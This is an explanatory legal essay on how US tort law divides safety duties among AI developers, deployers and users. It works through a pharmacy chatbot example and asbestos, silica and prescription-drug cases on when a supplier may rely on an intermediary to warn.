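# Dividing Safety Duties Among AI Developers, Deployers and End Users

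## Developers, deployers, end users and the duties to be divided

Most artificial intelligence (AI) products are the work of more than one company. A developer trains a model, the mathematical function at the core of the product, and releases it or sells access to it. A deployer builds the model into a product or service, or uses an AI system on other people. An end user uses the finished product, such as a patient, a child with a toy, or someone typing to a chatbot. When the product hurts somebody, a court has to decide which party should have prevented the harm, and whether the others had good reason to rely on that party to do so.

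Few statutes in the United States divide these duties. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls regulation before release "anemic", which leaves AI governed mostly by tort law, the largely judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation. Judges have long applied tort law to drugs and industrial materials that pass through several parties. The European Union divides duties by role in a statute, the AI Act, which uses different terms. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, the Act calls a company that builds a system on someone else's model a "provider" and whoever uses a system under its own authority a "deployer".

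### One request to a pharmacy's chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy chain's website has a chatbot built on another company's model. A customer with a cold asks it how many acetaminophen tablets she can take today. She does not mention that she has also been drinking a cold remedy that contains acetaminophen, which damages the liver when someone takes too much.

The developer shaped much of the answer months earlier. It trained the model on a vast amount of text and then fine-tuned it, which means training it further to change its behaviour. Ramakrishnan uses almost this question, about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine, to show that the developer has a choice. It cannot control the model's answers perfectly, but it can push them towards frankness or caution by training on examples of good replies and by writing principles that help to generate training data. Too much caution is also a problem,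 since most people who ask about doses have an innocent reason.

The pharmacy's software adds a system prompt to the customer's question, a set of standing instructions that the customer usually does not see. The prompt might limit the model to discussing over-the-counter medicines and require it to send any mention of overdose to a human pharmacist. The software may also add a package leaflet from the pharmacy's database. It then sends everything through an API, the paid connection to the developer's computers, where the model produces a reply. Sometimes a cloud company sits between the pharmacy and the developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists hosts such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure as separate actors in the chain. The pharmacy may filter the reply before it reaches the customer, who reads a few sentences and decides what to take.

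A developer that keeps its model behind an API retains considerable control over how the model is used. According to Ramakrishnan, it can log use, watch for suspicious queries, require proof of a customer's age or profession, correct the model, and suspend accounts. This control extends to copies that deployers fine-tune through the API. Any of these controls can fail. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gives up all of them on release, and a person with modest technical skill can train away the model's built-in safeguards.

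| | Model reached through the developer's API | Open-weight model that the pharmacy runs itself |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can see the requests it logs, but not the customer's circumstances. Can retrain the model, add filters and suspend the pharmacy's account. | Sees nothing after release. Can publish a warning or a better version, but cannot alter or recall the copies. |
| Deployer (the pharmacy) | Sees its own system prompt, database, filters and chat records, but not the training. Can change its own layer, fine-tune where the developer allows it, and switch the chatbot off. | Also holds the weights, and can retrain them or strip out safeguards. Alone has the means to monitor the service and shut it down. |
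| End user | Sees the reply and any warning beside it. Knows what else she has taken. Can ignore the answer or ask a pharmacist. | Has the same view and the same choices. |

Open weights make the model easier to inspect, but Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that the prompts, databases and connecting software around it can stay as closed to outsiders as before.

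### Six duties

The safety work on such a product consists of six duties: designing it safely, testing it, warning of its dangers, choosing customers carefully, monitoring use, and acting on the results. Almost none of these duties naturally belongs to a single party.

On design, *Regulating AI Agents* argues that some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are better handled once in the model than through overlapping safeguards at every downstream company. It is less clear who should handle dosage advice. The developer can train the model to ask about other medicines before it gives a dose, but a pharmacy that deploys the model can get much the same result with a line in the system prompt.

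Testing duties divide in a similar way. The developer can test the model on thousands of medical questions, but only the pharmacy can test it with the pharmacy's own prompt and leaflets. Neumann and Singh add that some faults come from combining components. In their example, an employee writes to a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database retrieves recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classifier labels the case a crisis, and the model writes a reply based on that label, so a passing complaint ends up as a formal report. Testing the model or the database separately could easily miss this.

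The developer warns the pharmacy, and the pharmacy warns the customer. Courts worked out, largely in cases about asbestos and other industrial materials, when a supplier may leave the final warning to its buyer. Choosing customers falls mainly to the developer, which can ask who wants API access and why.

Monitoring is of little use unless somebody acts on the results, and the law can require a manufacturer to do more than warn. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania case about a diet drug, in which the court described the manufacturer's duty as a continuum from a warning, through a stronger warning, to taking the product off the market. For an AI developer, suspending one deployer's account would fall somewhere in the middle.

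### Negligence, and duties to strangers

Negligence is the tort of causing harm through carelessness, and Ramakrishnan considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. A claimant has to prove a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and damage.

Suppose the pharmacy's customer takes too many tablets and her liver fails. The liver failure is the damage. Duty is easy to establish, because under the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. Breach means taking less care than a reasonably careful person would have. For example, the developer might have skipped tests on common medicines, or the pharmacy might have loaded an out-of-date leaflet.

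Causation is harder to prove, because the customer must show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct made the difference, not just that the chatbot's answer led to the overdose. If the developer skipped a round of testing, she has to show that the tests would have changed the outcome, which may be hard with a system as opaque as a large model. Ramakrishnan expects courts to help, because they have done so before. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about an overdose of a prescription drug, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned roughly that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

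The customer has never dealt with the developer and may not know its name. A century and a half ago, her claim would have failed because a manufacturer was liable only to the party it had a contract with. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the change to *MacPherson v. Buick*, decided by New York's highest court in 1916. Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer, and a wheel collapsed while he was driving. The court let him sue Buick, even though Buick was a company in the middle that had bought the wheel from another manufacturer. Buick had not inspected the wheel, and an inspection could have revealed the bad wood. Sharkey notes that after *MacPherson*, even a pedestrian hit by a defective car could sue.

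Foreseeability limits this wide duty, because a defendant answers only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person in its position could have foreseen. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), the developer and deployer of a system built for a single task often work together and can both foresee what might go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model is much further removed from the eventual injury, but that distance matters less for the dosage question. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) notes that people may use general chatbots for health purposes even where nobody promotes them for it, so a developer could hardly claim that a question about acetaminophen was unforeseeable. It may not foresee, however, what a particular pharmacy will do to the model.

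### When somebody else does wrong later

Another person's misconduct often comes between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. Lawyers call this an intervening cause. If it is so far outside what the defendant could have expected that it breaks the causal chain, they call it a superseding cause, and the defendant is not liable.

Under the *Restatement*, a defendant can still be liable for harm caused by someone else's crime if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Ramakrishnan's example is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's supreme court recognised that those who hold anthrax have a duty to guard against its theft and use for murder. Courts have been more lenient with ordinary commerce, holding that car dealers need not check whether a customer has a valid licence, even though some buyers will predictably drive badly. Judges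 reach that result by ruling that the dealer has no duty, so a jury never decides whether the dealer was careless.

Ramakrishnan also considers a case in which a developer gives a university a copy of its model's weights, the university carelessly fine-tunes them into a tool for diagnosing rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks no court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had some reason to suspect that the university would be careless. This exception matters a lot for a developer that offers its model through an API, because its logs may contain such a reason. If the logs show a pharmacy's chatbot recommending double doses week after week, the developer is no longer in the same position as one that supplied a sound model and heard nothing about how it was used.

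Sharkey would go further, citing *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that manufacturers of ship's equipment could owe sailors a warning about asbestos parts that others added later. Sharkey suggests that the developer of an image generator might likewise have to warn, or build safeguards, once it learns that people are fine-tuning the model on child sexual abuse material. The analogy is loose, because *DeVries* was a maritime case and the Court limited the duty to products that require the dangerous part. An image generator does not require abusive training data to work. A claim based on the developer's failure to act on what it knew seems stronger.

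### Three kinds of defect

In products liability, unlike in negligence, a court looks more at the product than at the seller's conduct. The *Restatement* recognises three kinds of defect, as set out in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a hairline crack that makes a bottle explode in someone's hand. Liability is strict, so the maker pays even if it took every care. A design defect is a flaw in the intended design itself. Most American courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and some require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative. For the pharmacy's chatbot, that might be a version that always asks what else the customer has taken. The third kind of defect is a missing or inadequate warning, which courts judge by what was reasonable. In practice, design and warning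 claims therefore come close to negligence claims, and most complaints about AI fall into these two categories. Ramakrishnan doubts that even an egregious flaw in a model's behaviour counts as a manufacturing defect.

Whether a chatbot is a "product" remains unsettled in American law. Sharkey would have courts ask whether a company mass-produces it and exposes many people to the same risk. Under that test, the general version of ChatGPT would be a product, while a model fine-tuned on one law firm's files might look more like a service. For the pharmacy, the test could put the model under one body of law and a heavily customised chatbot under another. Products liability also covers only sale and commercial distribution. In Ramakrishnan's reading, a developer that gives its weights away with no commercial motive would almost certainly fall outside products liability but would still be subject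 to negligence law. The American Law Institute, which writes the *Restatements*, has a project on civil liability for AI under way, and The ALI Adviser names Ramakrishnan as one of the project's reporters.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

These rules often leave two or three parties who could each have done something to prevent the harm. Calabresi, a scholar of accident law who later became the judge in *Zuchowicz*, offered a well-known way to choose among them, which is to put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Sharkey recommends this "cheapest cost avoider" test for AI and finds a Florida court already moving towards it. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a pedestrian struck by a driver for the ride-hailing company blamed its app for distracting the driver. The court treated the app as a product largely because Lyft was best placed to control the risk.

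Assigning a duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost is appealing but hard to do in practice, as a hypothetical example shows. Retraining the model to ask users about other medicines would cost the developer $500,000, while a well-tested system prompt would cost each deployer $4,000. If 50 of the developer's customers give advice on medicines, the prompts would cost $200,000 in total, less than retraining, but if 500 do, they would cost $2 million and retraining would be cheaper. The developer may not know how many of its customers give such advice, and a pharmacy may not know whether the model already asks about other medicines. In that case neither can compare the costs, and a judge who tries to do so years later will have the benefit of hindsight.

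Correctly identifying the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply does not settle how to divide the duties, because that party is rarely the only one that can help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues from the economics of accident law that when several parties can each reduce a risk, a rule that exempts one of them from liability encourages that party to spend too little on safety. If only the developer paid for harm from bad dosage advice, the pharmacy would have less reason to keep its leaflets current.

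*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes dividing the burden by layer, so that whoever controls a layer answers for its failures. This works when the fault is in one place, as with the stale leaflet. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a health chatbot gives dangerous misinformation in reply to a neutral question. The model's tendency to invent facts and the decision to use it for health advice both contributed, but nobody can trace the harm to a single setting. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison with soup, in which the ingredients have blended and the cook can't remove the one that tastes wrong.

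Liability can also discourage companies from investigating their products' dangers, because an investigation creates evidence for people who may later sue. Ramakrishnan warns that the need to prove causation also gives developers some incentive to release a model's weights openly, which is riskier than offering the model through an API. Without API logs, victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove that the attacker used a given model. Negligence law reduces this incentive a little, since a jury may find the decision to release the weights careless.

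What counts as cheap or costly depends on a society's tastes, a point that a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work, attributes to Calabresi. No accounting method will settle how much people lose when a chatbot refuses too many of their questions, so somebody has to decide.

A court can divide damages by percentage after the harm is done, but the companies have to decide much earlier which precautions to leave to one another. A developer that sells access to thousands of businesses can't supervise every conversation about cold tablets, and a pharmacy can't retrain the model. Each must rely on the other for some precautions, and both rely on the customer's good sense. The older cases on asbestos and prescription drugs, and the newer ones on AI, concern when a party may rely on another to take precautions and what it must first know about that party.

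## Asbestos in pipes: when a supplier may leave the warning to its buyer

California's rule on when a supplier may rely on its buyer to warn users comes from a case about cement pipe. Between 1969 and 1979 William Webb worked for a pipe supply company as a warehouseman and truck driver. Some of the pipe he handled was Transite, which Johns-Manville made from cement and asbestos and which left a dusty residue. The pipe had no warning label, and nobody told Webb that the dust could cause cancer or that he should wear a respirator. In January 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by inhaling asbestos fibres.

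Webb and his wife sued several companies, among them Special Electric, a broker. According to the California Supreme Court's opinion in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), Special Electric arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, from a South African mining company to Johns-Manville during the 1970s. It took a commission and never possessed the asbestos. The recipe for Transite did not call for crocidolite, but traces got into the pipe because Johns-Manville recycled broken bits of its other products, which could make up a fifth of the ingredients. Johns-Manville then sold the pipe to a distributor, which sold it to Webb's employer.

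Special Electric argued that it had no duty to warn a buyer as expert as Johns-Manville. Johns-Manville was the oldest and largest maker of asbestos products in the country, with a mine in Quebec and a research department, and it had known of the health hazards since the 1930s. Webb's own expert witness could not name an American company that knew more about asbestos.

The jury put 49% of the fault on Johns-Manville, 18% on Special Electric and 33% on others. It found that Special Electric had failed to warn, but rejected a claim that the asbestos was defectively designed. La Fetra (2016), in *California adopts sophisticated intermediary doctrine*, gives the award against Special Electric, the broker, as $900,000. The trial judge overturned the verdict, but an appeal court disagreed, and the state's supreme court agreed with the appeal court. The supreme court also adopted the sophisticated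 intermediary doctrine as a defence for suppliers. Courts elsewhere use other names for the doctrine, including "learned intermediary", though that term usually refers to the rule for drug makers who warn doctors.

### What the supplier has to prove

Everyone in a product's chain of distribution has a duty to warn of dangers they know about or could learn about from the available science. A supplier of a hazardous raw material owes that duty both to its buyer and to people who later encounter the material in a finished product. In California, a supplier that relies on its buyer to warn those people must prove two things to show that it met its duty to them.

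1. The supplier gave the buyer adequate warnings about the particular hazard, or sold to a buyer that it knew was aware, or should have been aware, of that specific danger.
2. The supplier actually relied on the buyer to warn the people further down the chain, and its reliance was reasonable.

The court made a narrow exception that lets a supplier sell to an expert buyer without a warning, because there is no point in telling a buyer what it already knows. The buyer's expertise alone does not satisfy the reliance requirement, since a company can know everything about a hazard and still fail to warn users. A supplier that never thought about end users also fails the requirement, even if its buyer was trustworthy, because it did not actually rely on the buyer to warn them.

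The supplier bears the burden of proof, so gaps in the evidence count against it. This matters a great deal for diseases that take decades to appear, because by then records are gone and few people remember what one company told another. The court softened the rule a little by allowing juries to infer reliance from circumstantial evidence of how the companies dealt with each other.

Whether the reliance was reasonable is usually a question for the jury, which weighs three factors:

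- **The gravity of the risk**, meaning both how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. A supplier of something extremely dangerous may have to take extra steps, such as asking the buyer how it warns its own customers.
- **The likelihood that the buyer will pass the warning on.** This depends on the buyer's knowledge, its reputation for care, its ability to reach users, and whether a warning would hurt its sales. It also helps the supplier if the buyer has its own legal duty to warn, since people may generally presume that others will obey the law. But a supplier cannot ignore known facts which suggest that this buyer might not.
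- **The feasibility of warning users directly.** A company that delivers a chemical by tank truck has no package to print a label on and often no idea who the end users are, whereas one that sells packaged goods can put a warning on the package. The comparison is less clear for a model sold through an API.

The court took these factors from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), section 2, comment i. They condense a much longer passage in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), section 388, comment n, which the Texas Supreme Court reproduced almost in full in *Humble Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Gomez* (2004). Under comment n, a warning to the middleman is only a means to an end, and the test is whether it gives "a reasonable assurance that the information will reach those whose safety depends" on it.

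Under comment n, the more serious the possible harm, the more reason a supplier needs to trust its buyer to pass on a warning. If careless use of a product could cause only trivial harm, the supplier may trust an ordinary buyer it has heard nothing bad about. If the harm could be grave, the supplier may need a positive reason for trust, such as past dealings, a good reputation or its own enquiries. If the danger is very great, even a buyer's record of care may not be enough, and the supplier may have to put the warning on the product where practicable.

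One passage in comment n is stricter than the short list of factors suggests. The drafters thought a supplier with no practical way to reach users might still have to pay for their injuries if it had reason to suspect its go-between was unreliable. On that view, a supplier that cannot warn users directly has to be more careful about whom it sells to.

### Why an expert buyer did not save the broker

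At trial, Special Electric argued that it owed no duty to warn a sophisticated buyer, but it never tried to show that it had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone, or asked for the jury to consider that defence. The court thought the company had arguably forfeited the defence, but went on to assume that it had not.

The evidence on warnings was mixed. Johns-Manville required its suppliers to ship asbestos in bags with an official caution label, but the general supervisor of its Long Beach plant recalled that the crocidolite bags had no such labels until the early 1980s. Special Electric also could not rely on its buyer's expertise. Johns-Manville clearly knew about the dangers of asbestos in general, but nothing in the record established that it knew how much worse crocidolite was. Special Electric could hardly assume that its customers knew this when there was evidence that one of its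 own salesmen had told them crocidolite was *safer* than other types, because he believed that it did not become airborne.

The case for reliance was weaker still, as the court found no evidence that Special Electric had counted on Johns-Manville to warn people like Webb. If it had, the jury could reasonably have thought its trust misplaced, because a former Johns-Manville employee testified that the company had failed to warn even its own workers before the mid-1970s. The opinion cites no proof that Special Electric knew this, but the test is what a reasonable supplier would have known. Johns-Manville sold unlabelled Transite pipe through ordinary distributors, so a supplier could have checked for warnings by looking at the pipe.

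The court decided only whether substantial evidence supported the jury's verdict. It did not rule that nobody could ever reasonably rely on Johns-Manville. Another jury might have found the broker not liable if it had seen better evidence of labels on the bags and of what the two companies expected of each other.

Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye, joined by Justice Ming Chin, agreed that the broker should lose but objected to the words "should be aware". Appellate Strategist reports that the court split five to two on those words. A supplier can warn a direct buyer with a line in the contract or on the packaging, so she saw no reason to let it guess what the buyer knew. She also worried that if each seller in a chain may assume the next one knows of a danger, the warning could disappear without anyone breaking the rule.

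The majority took the "should be aware" standard from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), which involved an air conditioning technician. Cantil-Sakauye thought the comparison was poor because a manufacturer cannot find out what every technician remembers from training, while a supplier deals directly with its buyer and can warn it.

She used Johns-Manville as her example of how easily a supplier can overestimate what an expert buyer knows. The company mined chrysotile, the more common form of asbestos, while crocidolite came only from South Africa and Australia. One expert witness put crocidolite at five to ten times as dangerous as chrysotile, and another at 500 times. Mesothelioma caused only about 0.4% of deaths among Quebec's asbestos miners and millers, so Johns-Manville would have learned little about the risk from its own mine. A former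 employee described research at trial, but it concerned product development.

The disagreement is narrower in practice than it looks, because the majority also asked whether the buyer knew or should have known of the specific danger, and did not accept general expertise as a substitute. Still, Cantil-Sakauye seems to have the stronger argument about cost. The majority's point that nobody needs to tell a buyer what it already knows explains why a supplier may stay silent when the buyer is aware of the danger, but does much less to explain why it may do so when the buyer merely should be aware.

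### The ski shop

In *Persons v. Salomon North America, Inc.* (1990), the California Court of Appeal upheld a jury verdict for Salomon, a distributor of ski bindings that had relied on a rental shop to warn skiers. Cathy Persons injured her knee in a fall when her rented bindings did not release. Her own boots were made of a thermoplastic that creates too much friction for those bindings to release safely unless someone treats the boots with silicone. Salomon knew about the problem and had not told her. But there was evidence that it had warned the shop through technical manuals and certification courses, and had explained how to recognise and treat such boots.

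Persons argued that Salomon could have put a sticker on the bindings. The court said that a sticker telling skiers to avoid thermoplastic boots would help only those who could recognise them. Her own expert admitted that he would have trouble identifying them in a ski shop and would have used a special measuring device to be sure. The instructions would not have fitted on a binding. But a technician at Cornice met each customer, could check the boots, and could lubricate them or refuse to rent. The shop also had its own legal duty to warn and could be sued for failing to do so.

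Salomon's reliance on the shop, Cornice, was reasonable even though nobody warned Persons, because the test was what Salomon had good reason to expect when it supplied the bindings. Salomon had told Cornice about the exact hazard and trained it to deal with the problem, and nothing in the opinion suggests that Salomon had cause to think Cornice careless. Special Electric could show none of this. Salomon also had more reason to rely on Cornice because the shop could remove the danger with a little silicone, rather than only pass on a warning.

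The court expressly left open what Salomon would owe to someone who bought the bindings directly. A direct sale might leave no trained technician between the company and the skier.

### When buyers are known to be careless

The hardest cases for this defence come when the supplier has reason to think its buyers don't warn people. In *Humble Sand*, Raymond Gomez left school after the ninth grade and, at 18, took a job at a Texas company that cleaned oilfield pipe by blasting it with flint. Blasting shatters flint into silica particles too small to see, which pass straight through a paper mask. Breathing them in over months or years causes silicosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs.

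Humble, a family business with eight employees, sold the flint in 100-pound bags. Its owner knew that the dust could kill. The label, which he had copied from a competitor, stated only that the product might injure health without "proper protective equipment". When Gomez asked his foreman about it, the foreman told him he would be all right as long as he wore his hood and mask. Gomez wore the hood while blasting, but took it off while the air was still full of dust and shovelled up the spent flint without it. He developed silicosis and, after a jury trial, won a judgment of about $2 million against Humble.

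The Texas Supreme Court held that Humble did not have to warn the blasting companies, because the whole industry had known about silicosis for decades. Humble argued that it did not have to warn their workers either, because employers had a legal duty to warn their own staff and it could rely on them to do so. The court rejected this argument because it would mean that no supplier ever had to warn a customer's employees about dangers the customer should know. Federal rules required hoods supplied with clean air, but the industry widely ignored them. In 1974, a government-sponsored survey of some 400 businesses found their breathing equipment "generally deplorable".

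Gomez still lost his judgment, and the court sent the case back for a new trial on whether better labels would have reached blasting workers generally and made them safer. Humble would bear the burden of proof. The court reasoned that either all flint suppliers in Humble's position had a duty to warn or none did, and it refused to make each supplier investigate its customers. California's test, by contrast, depends partly on what a reasonable supplier would have known about the particular buyer.

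Justice Harriet O'Neill, dissenting, wrote that in Humble's place she "wouldn't have a clue what to do" with the second trial. She asked whether the duty would lapse if two workers out of four ignored the label, or if only a fifth of the flint came in bags. Her objection is strong, since the majority accepted that a better label would have cost Humble almost nothing and would have saved Gomez. But the majority also feared that shifting responsibility to suppliers might make employers even less careful, and employers controlled most of the practical means of preventing silicosis.

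Schwartz, Behrens and Crouse (2006), in *Getting the Sand out of the Eyes of the Law*, wanted the court to go further and hold that sand suppliers have no duty to warn their customers' employees about silica. They argued that employers have known of the risk for decades and that workers' compensation should cover the harm careless employers cause. Behrens later helped write a brief for business groups supporting Special Electric in *Webb*. The paper's approach would make employers, who could most easily have prevented the harm, pay for it. But it also uses their carelessness to excuse the supplier, whereas under comment n a buyer's known carelessness is a reason for the supplier to do more.

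Buyers may also have a financial reason to keep quiet, as the Florida Supreme Court recognised in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2015). William Aubin supervised construction at a housing development in the early 1970s and breathed dust from drywall compounds and ceiling sprays. He did not know they contained asbestos, which Union Carbide had mined, processed and sold to the manufacturers. He later developed mesothelioma. The court reasoned that a supplier may not be able to count on a buyer to give a warning if the supplier knows the warning would make the buyer's product less valuable.

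Union Carbide knew a good deal about the danger. A 1967 report acknowledged that even brief exposure to asbestos dust could cause mesothelioma. The company presented evidence that it had regularly sent its customers the latest studies, while Aubin presented evidence that it had misled them into thinking the product was safe. A supplier that misled its buyers could not blame them for failing to pass on a warning they never received.

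A Union Carbide sales representative testified that the company could not identify end users or make its customers print warnings. The court did not think this settled the matter, noting that a manufacturer can require its buyer to use a particular form of warning. It agreed that a jury could consider the reliance defence in an asbestos case, but upheld the verdict because Union Carbide's proposed jury instructions misstated the law. The jury had put damages at $14,191,000, assigned 46.25% of the fault to Union Carbide, and divided the rest among four makers of the finished products.

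### Three neighbouring defences

Suppliers often plead the sophisticated intermediary doctrine alongside three other defences that sound much like it.

The sophisticated user rule applies when the *injured person* knew of the danger or should have known of it from training or experience. The technician in *Johnson* had the highest certification available for his trade, and people in that trade had known for decades that heating a common refrigerant could release a harmful gas, so the manufacturer did not have to warn him. Webb was a warehouseman with no such training, and Johns-Manville's expertise did not inform him of the danger.

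The component parts doctrine protects the supplier of a sound part that someone else builds into a dangerous product. The supplier is liable only if the part itself was defective and caused the injury, or if the supplier helped integrate it and the integration made the finished product defective. The doctrine exists because a company that sells valves or switches cannot monitor every machine that contains them. The California Supreme Court considered the limits of this defence in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), where sailors' families blamed valves on Navy ships for asbestos disease.

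The bulk supplier rule is a version of the component parts doctrine for raw materials. The leading California case is the California Court of Appeal's *Artiglio v. General Electric Co.* (1998), in which women with breast implants sued a company that had supplied silicone to the manufacturer. The court held that a supplier owes no duty of care to consumers of the finished product if four conditions are met:

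1. The material is not inherently dangerous.
2. The supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer.
3. The manufacturing process changes it substantially.
4. The supplier has only a limited role in creating the finished product.

The silicone supplier met all four conditions and won, even though it knew how the manufacturer was using its material. Special Electric would have failed the first condition because asbestos is inherently dangerous. Under the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, a supplier of a dangerous material still has a duty to warn end users, but may be able to satisfy it by relying on the buyer to warn them.

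The California Supreme Court set another limit in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties* (2016). A foundry worker blamed his lung disease on fumes and dust from materials used in metal casting. According to Advocate's *Appellate Reports and Shorter Takes*, the court held that the component parts defence does not apply when a material injures someone while being used as its supplier intended and has not become part of another finished product.

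### Why a warning to the buyer does not excuse a bad design

A supplier can defend itself against a claim that it failed to warn users by showing that it relied on an intermediary to warn them. This defence does not apply to a claim that the product should have been designed differently, because telling the buyer about a dangerous design does not change the design. In *Webb*, the jury rejected the design claim, so the court's opinion deals only with warnings.

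*Aubin* involved both claims. Raw materials such as sand are usually not open to design claims, since nobody designed them. But Union Carbide had repeatedly put its asbestos through a centrifuge to separate the fibres, formed it into pellets, and marketed it for products such as drywall compound. The Florida Supreme Court treated the processed asbestos as a designed product and asked whether it was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Aubin did not have to prove that a safer alternative existed, though he could offer evidence of one. Even if Union Carbide had given the drywall companies perfect warnings, it could not have defended itself against the design claim by saying it relied on them to warn users.

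## Prescription drugs: why warning the doctor is usually enough

A prescription drug maker that gives doctors an adequate warning has met its duty to warn, even if the patient never hears the warning. American courts call this the learned intermediary doctrine, and they apply it to many medical devices as well as drugs. The drug maker rarely has to prove that it relied on the doctor to warn the patient and had good reason to do so, whereas a company that supplies asbestos in California has to prove this about its buyer.

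The phrase comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), a case that the manufacturer lost. Cornish took chloroquine, which Sterling sold as Aralen, every day for about four years. The drug destroys retinal cells in a small percentage of patients, and it permanently damaged her sight. According to the opinion, the first medical article on the condition came out in October 1959. Sterling listed the danger on its product cards in 1960, but there was testimony that doctors did not regularly consult those cards. The company did not write to every doctor until January 1963, the month after Cornish stopped taking the drug.

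Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn of such a rare reaction. Some courts had accepted that argument for goods sold over the counter, because a label telling allergic people to avoid an ingredient doesn't help those who don't know they are allergic. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, thought prescription drugs were different because the manufacturer could tell the patient's doctor, "a learned intermediary", which symptoms to look for. Since the damage developed slowly, there was an excellent chance of preventing it. The court gave this as a reason Sterling should have warned doctors, and did not use it to excuse Sterling from warning patients. It also refused to let Sterling blame Cornish's doctors for failing to keep up with the medical literature.

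Judge John Minor Wisdom, in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), gave the classic justification for warning only the doctor. Prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently, and the doctor makes "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* later put the rule into section 6(d), which Justice O'Hern quoted in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999). The manufacturer of a prescription drug or device must give reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks to:

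1. doctors and other health professionals who are in a position to reduce the risks by acting on them; or
2. patients themselves, if the manufacturer knows, or has reason to know, that those professionals can't do this.

Courts apply the learned intermediary doctrine almost automatically because they treat it as a definition of the manufacturer's duty. Justice Groban explained for the California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024) that the manufacturer's duty runs to the doctor from the start, so the doctrine is neither a defence nor an exception. A court therefore does not ask whether the manufacturer relied on the particular doctor or whether that doctor was reliable. If the manufacturer warns the doctor adequately and the doctor doesn't pass the warning on, the patient can sue the doctor but not the manufacturer. If the manufacturer fails to warn the doctor, the patient can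 sue the manufacturer for that failure, but not for failing to warn her directly.

### What courts assume about doctors

Courts assume that the doctor knows both medicine and the patient. A manufacturer can list every known side effect, but it does not know which patients have a history of blood clots.

The doctor also decides whether the drug is right for that patient. The patient can't lawfully get it without a prescription, so someone with training has to weigh its benefits and dangers for her. Industrial buyers make no such decision about each person exposed to a product. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but it never considered whether William Webb should be exposed to it.

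Doctors have a legal duty of their own to tell patients about risks. In *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), the California Supreme Court required them to disclose the risks of a treatment, the risks of going without it and its chance of success. A patient whose doctor stays silent can therefore sue the doctor. But the doctor's duty alone can't justify the doctrine. Employers in the Texas sandblasting case also had a legal duty to warn their workers, and the court did not think that was enough to excuse every supplier.

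Lastly, courts have seen the doctor as the only practical way to warn patients. O'Hern quotes the legal scholar Lars Noah, who pointed out that pharmacists usually dispensed prescription drugs from bulk containers, so the manufacturer had no package to put a leaflet in. Judges also worried that direct warnings would undermine patients' trust in their doctors or scare patients away from treatment they needed.

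### Vaccination without a doctor's decision

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass vaccination clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist gave out the vaccine. Within 30 days Davis had symptoms of polio, and he never regained the use of his legs.

Six months earlier, the US Surgeon General had estimated that this type of vaccine caused less than one case of polio per million doses, mostly among adults. The Surgeon General also expected only about 0.9 in a million people over 20 to catch polio naturally that year. As Judge Merrill noted in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (1968), Davis ran about the same risk with the vaccine as without it. Nobody told him that he had a real choice about whether to take it.

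Wyeth had put a leaflet in each 100-dose bottle, but the pharmacist did not read it. Wyeth's salesman had told the local medical society about the risk. But he also managed the society's vaccination campaign, and Wyeth knew that the campaign gave the public no warning. Merrill held that a warning to the immediate buyer is not enough when no doctor weighs the risks for each patient. Wyeth had to warn people itself or require the society to do so, for example with posters or a form to read and sign.

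The society decided what was good for the population of eastern Idaho and its surroundings, but nobody made an individual judgment for Davis. Judge Hamlin's dissent overlooks this. He thought Wyeth had done its part by informing the society, which then chose to go ahead.

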